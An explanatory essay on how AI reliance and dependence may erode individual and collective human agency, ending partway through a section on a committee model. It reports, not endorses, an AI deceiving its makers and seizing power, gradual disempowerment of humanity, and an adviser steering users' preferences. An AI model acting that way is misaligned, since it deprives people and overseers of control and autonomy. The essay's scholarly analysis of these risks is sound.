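# Human agency and dependence as harms of advanced AI: how well grounded are the concerns?

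## What agency, reliance and dependence mean

Human agency is people's capacity to set their own goals and act effectively on them. Many critics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to erode that capacity. Some worry that individuals will become unable to write, remember or decide without a chatbot. Others worry that humanity as a whole will look on while AI systems run companies and governments. Unlike more familiar objections, such as job losses or AI-assisted crime, this one could apply even to systems that work well and that people are glad to use.

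Official bodies now share the concern. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI each week, and lists psychological dependency and the displacement of expertise among the outcomes policy should avoid. In November 2026, two groups of advisers to the European Commission wrote in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that individuals, organisations and societies are growing more dependent on AI. They asked that regulation always safeguard human agency.

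However, "dependence" can mean several things, and most people depend on electricity without thinking that this dependence harms them. A simpler example than AI helps distinguish these meanings.

### From reliance to dependence

On her first trip with a satellite navigation app, a driver follows its directions instead of reading a map. This is reliance, which means acting on the output of a person or system instead of working the matter out oneself. It is common and usually sensible, since nobody has time to check every diagnosis or train timetable.

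She has also begun cognitive offloading, which means passing mental work, such as remembering or reasoning, to something outside the head. The app now keeps track of the turns so she doesn't have to. Reliance and offloading often go together, but a person who writes her own shopping list offloads memory without relying on anyone else's judgement.

Overreliance means relying on a system where it is wrong or where one's own judgement would have done better. A driver overrelies on her navigation system when she follows its directions past a warning sign to a closed bridge. Without the sign, nobody would blame her, but she would still be overrelying, because the term describes a mismatch between trust and accuracy, whether or not the person is at fault. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice over other evidence such as the sign, makes these mistakes likely.

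Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a system does the work. After years of using a navigation app, a driver might no longer be able to plan a route from a map, and her son, who learned to drive with the app, might never have learned how. Offloading may lead to deskilling, but it doesn't have to. A driver who uses the app for only half of her journeys may stay in practice.

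Finally, her phone fails in an unfamiliar town and she cannot get home. This is dependence, a state in which doing without the system has become difficult or impossible.

Overreliance and dependence can each occur without the other, even though one leads to the other in the story. The driver at the bridge overrelied on the app when she could still have driven home by map, so she was not yet dependent on it. A driver who crosses an unfamiliar city every day with an app that is always right depends on it without overrelying on it. An outage or a steep rise in price would leave her stuck, however good the directions are. Better AI can therefore reduce overreliance while deepening dependence, since a more accurate system gives people fewer reasons to practise without it.

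Dependence does not require deskilling either. Suppose the driver reads maps as well as ever, but shops have stopped selling them and the council has taken down the road signs. She now needs the app because her surroundings have changed, so the practice that would restore a lost skill would not end her dependence.

### More agency, less autonomy

Autonomy is self-rule, which means acting on ends and judgements that are one's own. It is easily confused with agency, but the navigation app can affect the two differently. The app extends the driver's agency by letting her reach more places, more quickly. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) argues that tools in general extend agency, because they add to what people can think and do and so make new desires and plans possible. But the app might also recommend places to stop and let restaurants pay to appear first. If after a year she eats where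 the app sends her and has come to think of these places as her favourites, her autonomy has shrunk because somebody else has helped choose her ends, even though she has more agency and achieves more of those ends than ever.

Swarup approaches the same problem by imagining an adversary who wants to reduce someone's agency. The crude method is to block the person's actions. The adversary can also spoil the person's planning, steer their desires and choice of goals, convince them that what they want is out of reach, damage their ability to tell true from false, or leave them with only bad options. Steering goals is the hardest to notice because the victim's plans still succeed. Swarup adds that the same effects can occur without an adversary, and that people who cannot detect interference with their agency cannot correct for it. For example, the driver who does not know about the paid listings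 cannot correct for them.

Not every delegation has this effect. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a passenger in a driverless car who sets the destination and leaves the route to the car, giving up control over the means but keeping control over the end. In practice the two can be hard to separate, because choosing a route may also mean choosing between a fast journey and a beautiful one. The paper treats agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, and learning from results. On that view a person can lose some agency and keep the rest, as when the driver who can no longer plan a route still decides to visit her sister.

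Scholars disagree about how agency and autonomy are related. Chai and Railton treat autonomy as one dimension of agency and define it as exercising the other capacities without outside control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, instead treat agency as one part of autonomy. The other part is authenticity, which means having values and motives that do not come from manipulation or deception. They say both parts rest on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it matters in practice because a study of "autonomy" might measure a skill, a feeling of ownership or freedom from manipulation, and a result about one of these may not hold for the others.

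### One driver and the whole town

Collective agency is people's capacity to decide together, through institutions, what happens to them and to change course. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. For example, a town can decide to keep lorries away from its school.

Suppose now that every driver in the town uses the same app. Each driver gets home sooner, but the app's routing now determines which streets fill with traffic. The council has removed its signs and dismissed its traffic engineers, so it cannot change the pattern without asking the company. Each driver has gained agency, but the town as a whole has lost it, and no driver can fix this alone by going back to paper maps. Conversely, a town whose residents cannot read a map might still govern its roads well if its council can inspect the routing software and order changes to it. Evidence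 about whether individuals are keeping their skills therefore does not show whether humanity is keeping control.

A simpler form of collective dependence already exists. According to the United Nations panel, most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, and most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions.

People also value agency for two reasons. The first is that agency is a means to a good life. On this view, the driver should choose her own restaurants because she knows what she likes, so the reason weakens if the app comes to predict her tastes better than she can. The second is that agency is good in itself, so she loses something by not choosing even if she enjoys every meal. Which reason a critic has in mind matters much more if AI becomes reliably better than people at running their affairs than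 it does while AI makes frequent mistakes.

### What counts as harm

On a common philosophical account, something harms a person when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, not necessarily worse off than before. The driver's son never could read a map, so he has lost no skill, but he may be worse off than if he had learned. His mother's skill might have faded with age even without the app. A study that measures people's skills before and after they start using AI has to rule out other causes of decline, such as ageing.

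"Otherwise" also needs to be specified. Suppose the driver attempts 100 trips to unfamiliar places under three arrangements: a paper map, an ordinary app that lets her map-reading skills decline, and an app designed to keep her in practice, for example by asking her to choose between routes.

| Arrangement | Trips completed if the app always works | Trips completed if the app never works | Expected trips completed if the app works 90% of the time |
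|---|---|---|---|
| Paper map only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ordinary app | 98 | 40 | 92.2 |
| App that keeps her in practice | 97 | 75 | 94.8 |

The ordinary app is clearly better for her than no app, by about 12 trips, but worse than the better-designed app, by between two and three. If the app worked 99% of the time, the ordinary version would be better than both alternatives, with 97.4 trips against 96.8 for the better-designed one. Much of the dispute over AI and dependence involves the same two comparisons. Defenders of the technology tend to compare it with its absence, while critics often compare it with what its makers could have built instead, so both can be right about the facts.

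The comparison should suit the decision. Someone deciding whether to use AI at all needs to know what life without it would be like. An engineer or regulator choosing between designs needs to compare those designs with each other. Companies sometimes use a third comparison, which Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk: how much a new model adds to the risk that existing models or other technologies already pose. This test can mislead when several products cause a harm together. If five companies sell nearly identical navigation apps, each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, even if the five together have left nobody in town able to read a map.

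The table counts only completed trips. Counting trips can't settle whether losing the ability to read maps is bad in itself for a driver whose app never fails, because that is a question of value.

### How risk lists state the concern

The most comprehensive catalogue of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them into 24 categories (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). One category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, become "cognitively enfeebled", or lose "the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". A neighbouring category, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers trusting or relying on AI in ways that lead to emotional or material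 dependence, or to harm in critical situations such as a medical emergency.

These definitions are useful for classifying risks but less useful for testing claims. The first combines a feeling with two losses of capacity, but people can feel in charge when they are not, like the driver with her favourite restaurants. The second combines overreliance with dependence. Both categories are in a domain called "human-computer interaction", while the concentration of power among those who control AI is in a separate domain of socioeconomic harm. A reader who looked up only the category named after human agency would therefore find little about institutions.

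For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on the same 24 categories of risk over three rounds in late 2025. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when the specialists picked the three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth when they rated severity over the next five years. The severity scale defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, with a parallel standard for intangible harms such as damage to democratic norms. The researchers suggest two possible explanations for the difference in ranking, but there isn't enough evidence in the data to choose between them. The scale may have missed part of what worried people. Alternatively, because specialists rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list, they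 may have picked overreliance because it is much discussed.

Large companies rarely discuss loss of human agency at length. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for mentions of the 24 risks. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements, and loss of human agency was not among them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the fullest official review of the evidence. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio and colleagues list "risks to human autonomy" among the systemic risks of AI, along with its effects on the labour market. They review four ways AI could affect autonomy: declining cognitive skills, automation bias, emotional dependence on chatbots, and a worsening supply of information. They also describe benefits,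 such as freeing people to think about other things when they offload mental tasks to AI, and making medical or scientific topics easier to understand.

They are cautious about the evidence, especially for the larger claims. On automation bias, they cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. They call research on how AI affects critical thinking "nascent". One of the main studies they cite, with 666 participants, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking, but this correlation could equally arise if less reflective people use AI more. Findings on AI companions, chatbots built for emotional engagement, are mixed. They call the possibility that many individual losses could add up to society-wide damage "highly speculative" and say that methods to detect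 such damage are lacking.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for these gaps. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions between people and AI. Companies hold most of the data on how people use their systems, and few studies have followed users for long, so it is hard to tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. These gaps do not show that the risk is small, because slow harms would be among the last to appear in such evidence.

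### Four positions

People hold four broad positions on these questions. The first is that AI harms individuals by weakening their skills and judgement and by drawing some of them into unhealthy attachments. Its claims are mostly about people alive now, and researchers can test many of them.

The second concern is that humanity could lose its collective power, perhaps through gradual disempowerment, in which many small replacements of people by AI add up. Saeri and colleagues summarise one argument that AI could weaken ordinary people's check on the powerful, which they have because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. Someone can accept this argument and still think that chatbots are good for most of their users.

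Sceptics, the third group, think the concerns are overstated because people have adapted to earlier tools, the studies are weak, or institutions will keep control of the systems they adopt. The fourth group agrees with the second that authority may pass to machines, but favours some degree of handover, the deliberate transfer of decision-making authority from people to AI systems, in matters where the systems would decide better or more fairly.

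## The case that dependence on AI harms individuals

Critics who hold the first position mostly accept that AI works and benefits its users, but they worry about the effects of using it every day. *Offloading Ourselves* (Boyd, 2026), written on behalf of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, starts from the old idea that people are what they repeatedly do. It argues that using AI for one more task on a busy afternoon seems to bring a large benefit with almost no downside, and that the cumulative effect becomes clear only in retrospect.

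One of Boyd's examples is the poet Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness and began using ChatGPT to cope with low energy and its effects on her thinking. At first it restored her sense of agency. Then she uploaded her own books so it could imitate her style, and as its drafts came closer to what she had been trying to write, she began to feel that she was the derivative one. She concluded that writers could lose not only a skill but also "the felt life of the mind at work".

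The argument behind such stories has four premises:

1. People develop and keep their powers of judgement by using them.
2. AI makes it easier, on each occasion, to leave those powers unused.
3. The cost comes late and is hard to see, so people do not weigh it when they choose.
4. These powers matter beyond the delegated task, among other things for noticing when the AI is wrong.

If all four are true, people who take the convenient option each time can end up with weaker judgement than they would have chosen.

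The first three premises are empirical claims about how skills develop, how people choose and what people notice, so studies could disprove any of them. The fourth is partly empirical, because researchers can test whether an unpractised person catches an AI's errors. But whether these powers are also worth having for their own sake is a question of value.

### Kant and Mill on using one's own judgement

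The worry is much older than computers. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant described adults who stay minors all their lives because it is comfortable. They rely on a book to think for them, a pastor to act as their conscience and a physician to choose their diet, and need not exert themselves as long as they can pay. Kant blamed this on laziness and cowardice, not lack of intelligence. He also blamed the guardians who keep people dependent and then warn them how dangerous it would be to think for themselves.

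Kant objects to readers who let a book replace their own thinking. He does not object to books themselves, since the same essay defends the scholar who writes for the reading public. His account supports the second premise, that dependence is the comfortable choice, but gives less support to the idea that the damage lasts. Kant says that a person who has never tried to think alone is incapable of it at first, but would learn after a few failed attempts.

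The first premise comes from Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". Mill was attacking conformity to custom, and gave three reasons not to follow it blindly. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be right for them but not suit you. And even when a custom is sound and suits you, following it merely because it is custom gives you no practice in working out what is best.

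Suppose a newly promoted manager asks a chatbot how to handle every dispute in her team. Mill's first two reasons concern the quality of the advice, so they weaken as AI improves and learns more about her circumstances. The third applies even when the advice is perfect, because following it gives her no practice in deciding. But Mill also thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before you were born. He wanted adults to interpret other people's experience in their own way, and the manager does this if she asks the chatbot for options and then works out which one fits.

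### Vallor on moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied the same idea to moral choices. Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor follows Aristotle, who thought that good conduct requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire this ability through practice rather than from a textbook. Someone learning to be honest, for example, starts by copying an honest person and learns with practice whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it. This skill doesn't guarantee good conduct, but well-meaning people who lack it will often fail to act well.

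Vallor's main example is war. An officer who supervises semi-autonomous weapons may have a fraction of a second to veto a strike, and may have to watch dozens or hundreds of machines at once. Approving the machines' choices exercises far fewer of her skills than making the choices herself.

More time to decide would not solve the problem. A system might detect an attack on a government network and ask an officer for permission to strike back. On Vallor's account, the officer is qualified to overrule the system only if she has made many similar decisions and learned from how they turned out. But once the system makes these decisions, officers stop getting the practice. The first supervisors can draw on what they learned before the automation, but their successors will have no comparable experience. Vallor doubts that simulators could replace this practice, because a simulated decision lacks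 the moral weight of a real one.

She also thinks something would be lost even if the machines chose better than soldiers do, much as people regret the disappearance of a craft even when factory goods are just as good. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) describes a similar worry from Eisikovits and Feldman, that technically perfect AI would still deprive people of practical wisdom.

Vallor does not treat this outcome as certain. She writes that whether a technology deskills people is "an empirical question", and office computers often moved workers from filing and copying to more demanding tasks. AI could also train moral skill, for example by giving soldiers feedback on how well their decisions match standards of honour and restraint. In a later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she concluded that market and cultural forces did not favour these better uses.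 But she told the magazine Nautilus that AI should keep advancing under wise direction.

The direct evidence for moral deskilling is thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that this literature consists mostly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. The one classroom quasi-experiment it describes found a modest effect.

People practising hard choices also make mistakes, which often harm others. The manager learns to handle disputes partly by handling some of them badly. If a chatbot would have advised her well, keeping her in practice means accepting some unfair treatment of her team now so that her judgement is better later. Vallor faces a harder version of this problem, since she agrees that any reduction in civilian deaths would count in favour of autonomous weapons. She thinks the best option may be for armies to automate only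 those decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, and leave soldiers real decisions elsewhere.

### Does delegating a task leave judgement unused?

Skills need practice, but someone who delegates a task may still be practising judgement. Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, points out that people have long handed mental work to accountants and personal assistants. Having a lawyer and a finance team does not usually worsen a company director's judgement. She still practises it when she chooses whom to trust, compares what they tell her and lives with the results.

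Delegation might even leave more room for thought. Danaher reconstructs an argument from the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who compared acts of thought to cavalry charges in a battle, which are limited in number and should be saved for decisive moments. On this argument, a tool that handles trivial matters leaves people with more thought for important ones. The writer Nicholas Carr objected that this assumes people will spend the saved effort on harder thinking and will still be capable of it. Even the Cosmos Institute's essay *On the Noble Uses of AI*, which sides with Whitehead, concedes that people may not use their freedom this way.

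The first premise is also in tension with the fourth. If judgement is one general ability, the manager can maintain it through the decisions she does not delegate. If it is a set of separate skills, she may get worse at handling disputes while still judging budgets well, but then the loss does not spread beyond the delegated task, contrary to the fourth premise.

Critics can answer that AI covers far more tasks than an accountant or a calculator. A manager who consults the same system about disputes, budgets, her health and her children may have no part of her life left in which to practise her own judgement. The argument is therefore much stronger against using AI for nearly everything than against using it for a few things. How she uses it matters too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that lost practice is not unique to AI, and focuses instead on whether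 people who delegate can still deliberate and evaluate the outcome.

Even selective use can weaken a particular skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a decision-maker who always delegates the same kind of task first, because this frees the most attention for everything else. Since this is usually a sensible policy, the paper offers no sure remedy. It suggests that people watch for decline in their own abilities, and expresses the hope that some will lose technical skills but gain better judgement.

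### Would people take the easy option and miss the cost?

The way companies build AI gives the second premise some support. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports experiments on skill loss, argues that systems optimised for immediate helpfulness may undermine their users' abilities in the long run. But people do choose effort when they value it. Boyd mentions orienteers, who cross forests with a map and compass for sport, and honours students at the University of Tulsa. According to the philosopher Jennifer Frey, these students almost never used AI to cheat because they felt their own humanity was at stake. However, they had joined an unusual programme, and hardly anyone feels that way about routine work such as writing a quarterly report. The premise is most plausible for work that people do for its results, particularly when their rivals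 use AI.

The third premise is more important than it looks, because many small losses leave people worse off overall only if they fail to see the losses or cannot stop once they do. Suppose that the manager faces 200 disputes and the chatbot saves her 30 minutes on each. If each delegation also causes her 10 minutes of later trouble through lost skill, delegating all of them leaves her about 67 hours ahead. If it causes 40 minutes of later trouble, she ends up about 33 hours behind, but a manager who could see that would decline the chatbot's help the first time.

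There is good reason to think people might fail to see these harms. As *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out, a person and an AI together may perform better in the short term while the person's unaided ability declines. The manager's disputes would go well, and neither she nor her employer would have cause for concern until she had to handle one alone. However, people have learned to take account of other delayed harms, such as those of a poor diet, and an employer could occasionally test staff without the AI.

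Defenders of new technology often answer such worries by pointing to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. Danaher thinks this reply is too hasty. Writing and AI assistants may change people's thinking in different ways, and the benefits of writing are obvious only in hindsight, which nobody yet has about AI.

### Does checking an answer require the skill to produce it?

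The fourth premise depends heavily on Vallor's claim that supervisors must have practised making the decisions they supervise. Boyd quotes a similar worry from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who asks how anyone can learn to verify work in a field when AI keeps them from mastering it.

The claim is too strong as a general one, because people can check a system without being able to do its job when results are quick and clear. Diners, for example, can tell a bad meal without being able to cook. But the manager may never find out whether she was right to dismiss someone, so she has little except her own judgement to help her assess the chatbot's advice. The claim is strongest for questions whose answers are contested or slow to emerge, which include most moral questions. Even then, a person with good judgement may not use it, since people sometimes follow wrong advice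 that they could have caught.

Judgement also helps people decide when to abandon an old conclusion. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines epistemic agency as the capacity to form, revise and endorse beliefs for reasons one recognises as one's own. If the manager accepts that an employee needs close supervision but never learns why, she can't tell when the reason no longer applies, and she may go on supervising him closely for years.

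The more reliable AI becomes, the more the fourth premise rests on the value of good judgement in itself.

### Koralus's dilemma

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that delegation has a hidden downside, which the benefits may still outweigh. Boyd describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, who used ChatGPT to produce practice problems in a format that her screen reader could handle. With its help she succeeded in required science and maths courses, so refusing it would have left her with less agency.

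Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that everyone is moving towards a choice between losing agency and losing autonomy. Modern life presents people with more options and higher stakes than they can think through. Those who refuse AI's help will lose agency, because they will become less effective, especially in competition with people who accept it, and may eventually lose faith in their ability to act at all. Those who accept help from systems that frame their choices and recommend what to do will lose autonomy, because their priorities will come less and less from themselves. Koralus calls this "autocomplete for life".

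One possible solution is a benevolent AI that gently steers people towards what is good for them. Koralus compares this to nudging, which means changing how a choice is set up, without removing any options, so that more people choose well. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus accepts some nudges but thinks AI would make the method dangerous, for two main reasons.

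The first concern is accountability. Everyone can see and argue about a warning label on a soda bottle, but if an AI shows each person different warnings, people lack the shared experience that would let them object together. The second is that people who follow defaults get less practice at adapting. Until the 1990s, many employees in Europe and the United States could count on a final-salary pension and had little need to plan. Koralus suggests that this probably left them less able to cope when pensions changed. AI could extend the same effect to nearly every kind of decision.

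Koralus's proposed solution is an AI that asks good questions. The proposal rests on an account of what makes a judgement one's own. Roughly, a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning) if the person would keep it whichever relevant questions she considered. She does not have to consider them all, which would be paralysing, but she must respond to those that come up. For example, a hungry customer in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and would make the same choice after careful thought. If a banner showing what is popular nearby made him order something else for fear of missing out, he would not stand by that choice on reflection. The banner would have reduced his autonomy even though every option remained open.

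By contrast, a good philosophy tutor raises questions that test a student's view without pushing her own conclusion, and if the student changes his mind, the new view is still his. An AI that worked this way might ask the manager whether she has heard both sides, or whether she would decide the same way if the other employee had complained first. Koralus adds that users should control their own systems, keep their deliberations private and be able to choose among competing providers, so that no company or government can steer everyone at once.

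If such a system worked, it would show that AI can help people without steering them, and the dilemma could be avoided. But questions can steer too. A chatbot that asked only about the risks of dismissing an employee would push the manager towards keeping him. Koralus recognises this and requires the system itself to aim at the truth. The manager would then need some judgement of her own to tell whether it does.

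Answering questions also takes time, and the manager turned to the chatbot to save time. Koralus wants the system to keep this burden small, but a direct answer will often be quicker. Companies can build chatbots that ask guiding questions, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT's study mode, but persuading tired people to use them is harder. If providers compete, as Koralus recommends, the manager could easily switch to a chatbot that just tells her what to do.

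## The case that humanity could lose its collective power

Companies and governments face stronger pressure to delegate to AI than a tired individual does, because rivals who delegate more can put them out of business or overpower them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this pressure could slowly deprive humanity of its influence over the economy, the state and culture.

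Earlier warnings about AI and human survival mostly concerned people misusing it, or a system that deceives its makers and then seizes power. In this account, humanity can lose its power without anyone seizing it. AI systems take over one role after another because they do the work better or more cheaply, and by the time people object, they have lost the means to influence what happens.

### Why institutions have served people so far

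The argument starts with two reasons institutions serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because someone pays for her own work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI could do nearly all mental work more cheaply,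 there would be few tasks left to move to. Wages would largely disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to build more inclusive institutions. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated security force would not refuse, and it might detect a protest early enough to stop it.

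The best available precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, predicts that governments funded by AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens in the same way. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf monarchies. Both are high-income countries that spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, so they are better evidence that a state can provide for people without answering to them. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so outside income doesn't always destroy accountability that already exists. But even Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, and no oil state shows what would happen if a government didn't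 need its people for anything.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar personality in another company's model. The example shows a pattern passing from one AI system to another, but people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining.

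### Competition and spillover

Suppose ten freight companies use AI to set prices and have staff approve every change. One company drops the approval step, reacts faster and undercuts the rest. The other nine can drop it too or lose customers, and all ten may end up with less human control than any of them wanted. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, especially in defence, where a slow decision could lose a war.

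Companies have other incentives to replace people with AI. AI systems can work without rest, and companies can copy them, which they cannot do with an experienced employee. Employers also have to follow rules on wages, safety and social security for people but not for software. Expecting automation can also encourage it, because if students and companies stop investing in a skill they think AI will soon have, there will be fewer skilled people to choose instead of the AI.

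None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. The freight companies' software may do exactly what its owners ask.

Governments might correct the market, as they have before, and voters and the press might correct governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies also influence governments and the public. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the more they succeeded, the more money they would have to spend on it.

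Even a policy that protects people's incomes can weaken their influence over the government. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens come to depend on the government's payments when it no longer needs their taxes. Their security then depends on the government continuing to support them even though it has fewer practical reasons to.

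Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in human extinction.

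The evidence supports the milder outcome better than the extreme one. The Gulf monarchies show that people can be well off and have little power. People would go hungry in a very rich economy only if everyone who still had influence were also unwilling or unable to feed them, and the paper offers less support for that step.

The proposed remedies include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mainly stopgaps, because the more a limit burdens companies and countries, the more they gain by evading it. They write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

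### Would it help if AI did what people intend?

Much research on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means building systems that do what people want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this is not enough, because a system can change what people want. An AI that aims to satisfy its users can meet their demands or make those demands simpler and easier to meet. This can happen without the system planning it. If users with predictable tastes give better ratings, a system trained on ratings may learn to make tastes more predictable. Users may not notice the change and may still feel in control.

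Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run. The value the person placed on each option drifted at random, and without AI the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI adviser that recommended whichever option it predicted the person would value most, and slightly raised the value of what it recommended. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random drift, yet the person ended up choosing a single option. The adviser was truthful and had no goals of its own. The person's total reward went up, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed a problem.

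Such a small nudge can matter because it is consistent. If a value moves one unit up or down at random 10,000 times, it typically ends about 100 units from where it began, since most of the moves cancel. Ten thousand nudges of 1/200 of a unit add up to 50 units if they all go in the same direction.

The simulated person, however, never gets bored, talks to a friend or has a reason for preferring anything. More things keep a real person's preferences stable. Narrowing isn't always a loss either, since someone who tries four hobbies and settles on one has also reduced her options. The simulation shows that an honest and helpful adviser could narrow people's choices, but not how often this would happen.

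Mitelut and colleagues also offer a formal definition of an agency-preserving interaction. It treats agency as the future availability of worthwhile goals that a person can actually achieve. Each goal *g* gets a score *f*(*g*), which combines its contribution to the person's long-term well-being with her ability to achieve it. Her agency *F* at a given time is the sum over all her goals:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₙ)

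To evaluate an action, the AI predicts the new scores and adds them up again. A plain sum would let a large gain in one goal make up for the loss of another, so the definition includes a weight *U* for each goal:

*K* = *U*₁*f*(*g*₁) + *U*₂*f*(*g*₂) + … + *U*ₙ*f*(*g*ₙ)

The weight is 1 if the goal's score has stayed the same or risen, and a penalty factor, ζ, if the score has fallen. A wider version, *K*ʷ, adds up the scores of everyone the action affects. An agency-preserving AI then chooses the action with the highest sum of *K*ʷ and the AI's estimate of how well the person will think the action serves her intention.

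Suppose a student could become a doctor or a musician, and each goal scores 10, so her agency is 20. An AI adviser considers a plan that would raise medicine to 18 and cut music to 4. The plain sum would rise to 22. With a penalty factor of 0.25, music would count for 1 and the total would be 19, so on this measure the student would be better off without the plan.

However, the formula doesn't penalize a plan for eliminating a goal, because the penalty multiplies what remains of that goal. If another plan raised medicine to 21 and cut music to zero, the total would be 21, higher than the 20 she started with. Subtracting a fixed amount for each lost goal would fix this.

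A harder problem is deciding who gives the scores. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to give them, because people cannot foresee the effects of very complex actions. They accept that calculating the effects on everyone may be impossible, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical substitute. But an AI that decides which futures are worth keeping open for people has taken over an important judgement from them. The definition also adds up individuals' options without taking into account who governs, so a country with a wide choice of careers but no elections could score well.

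### A committee with AI members

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, deals directly with who governs. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a collective decision whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

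Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency, each of which can be illustrated with a small committee.

Five councillors decide by majority vote what to do with a disused hospital site. Any three of them can settle the matter, so there are 10 minimal decisive coalitions, all entirely human.

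The first route is disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the council automates the work of two councillors and abolishes their seats, three people remain and any two can decide. All three minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, but fewer people now hold power.

Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding group. Suppose the council keeps all five councillors and adds two AI members with full votes. A majority is now four out of seven, which gives 35 minimal coalitions. Only five are all human, while 20 contain one AI member and 10 contain both.

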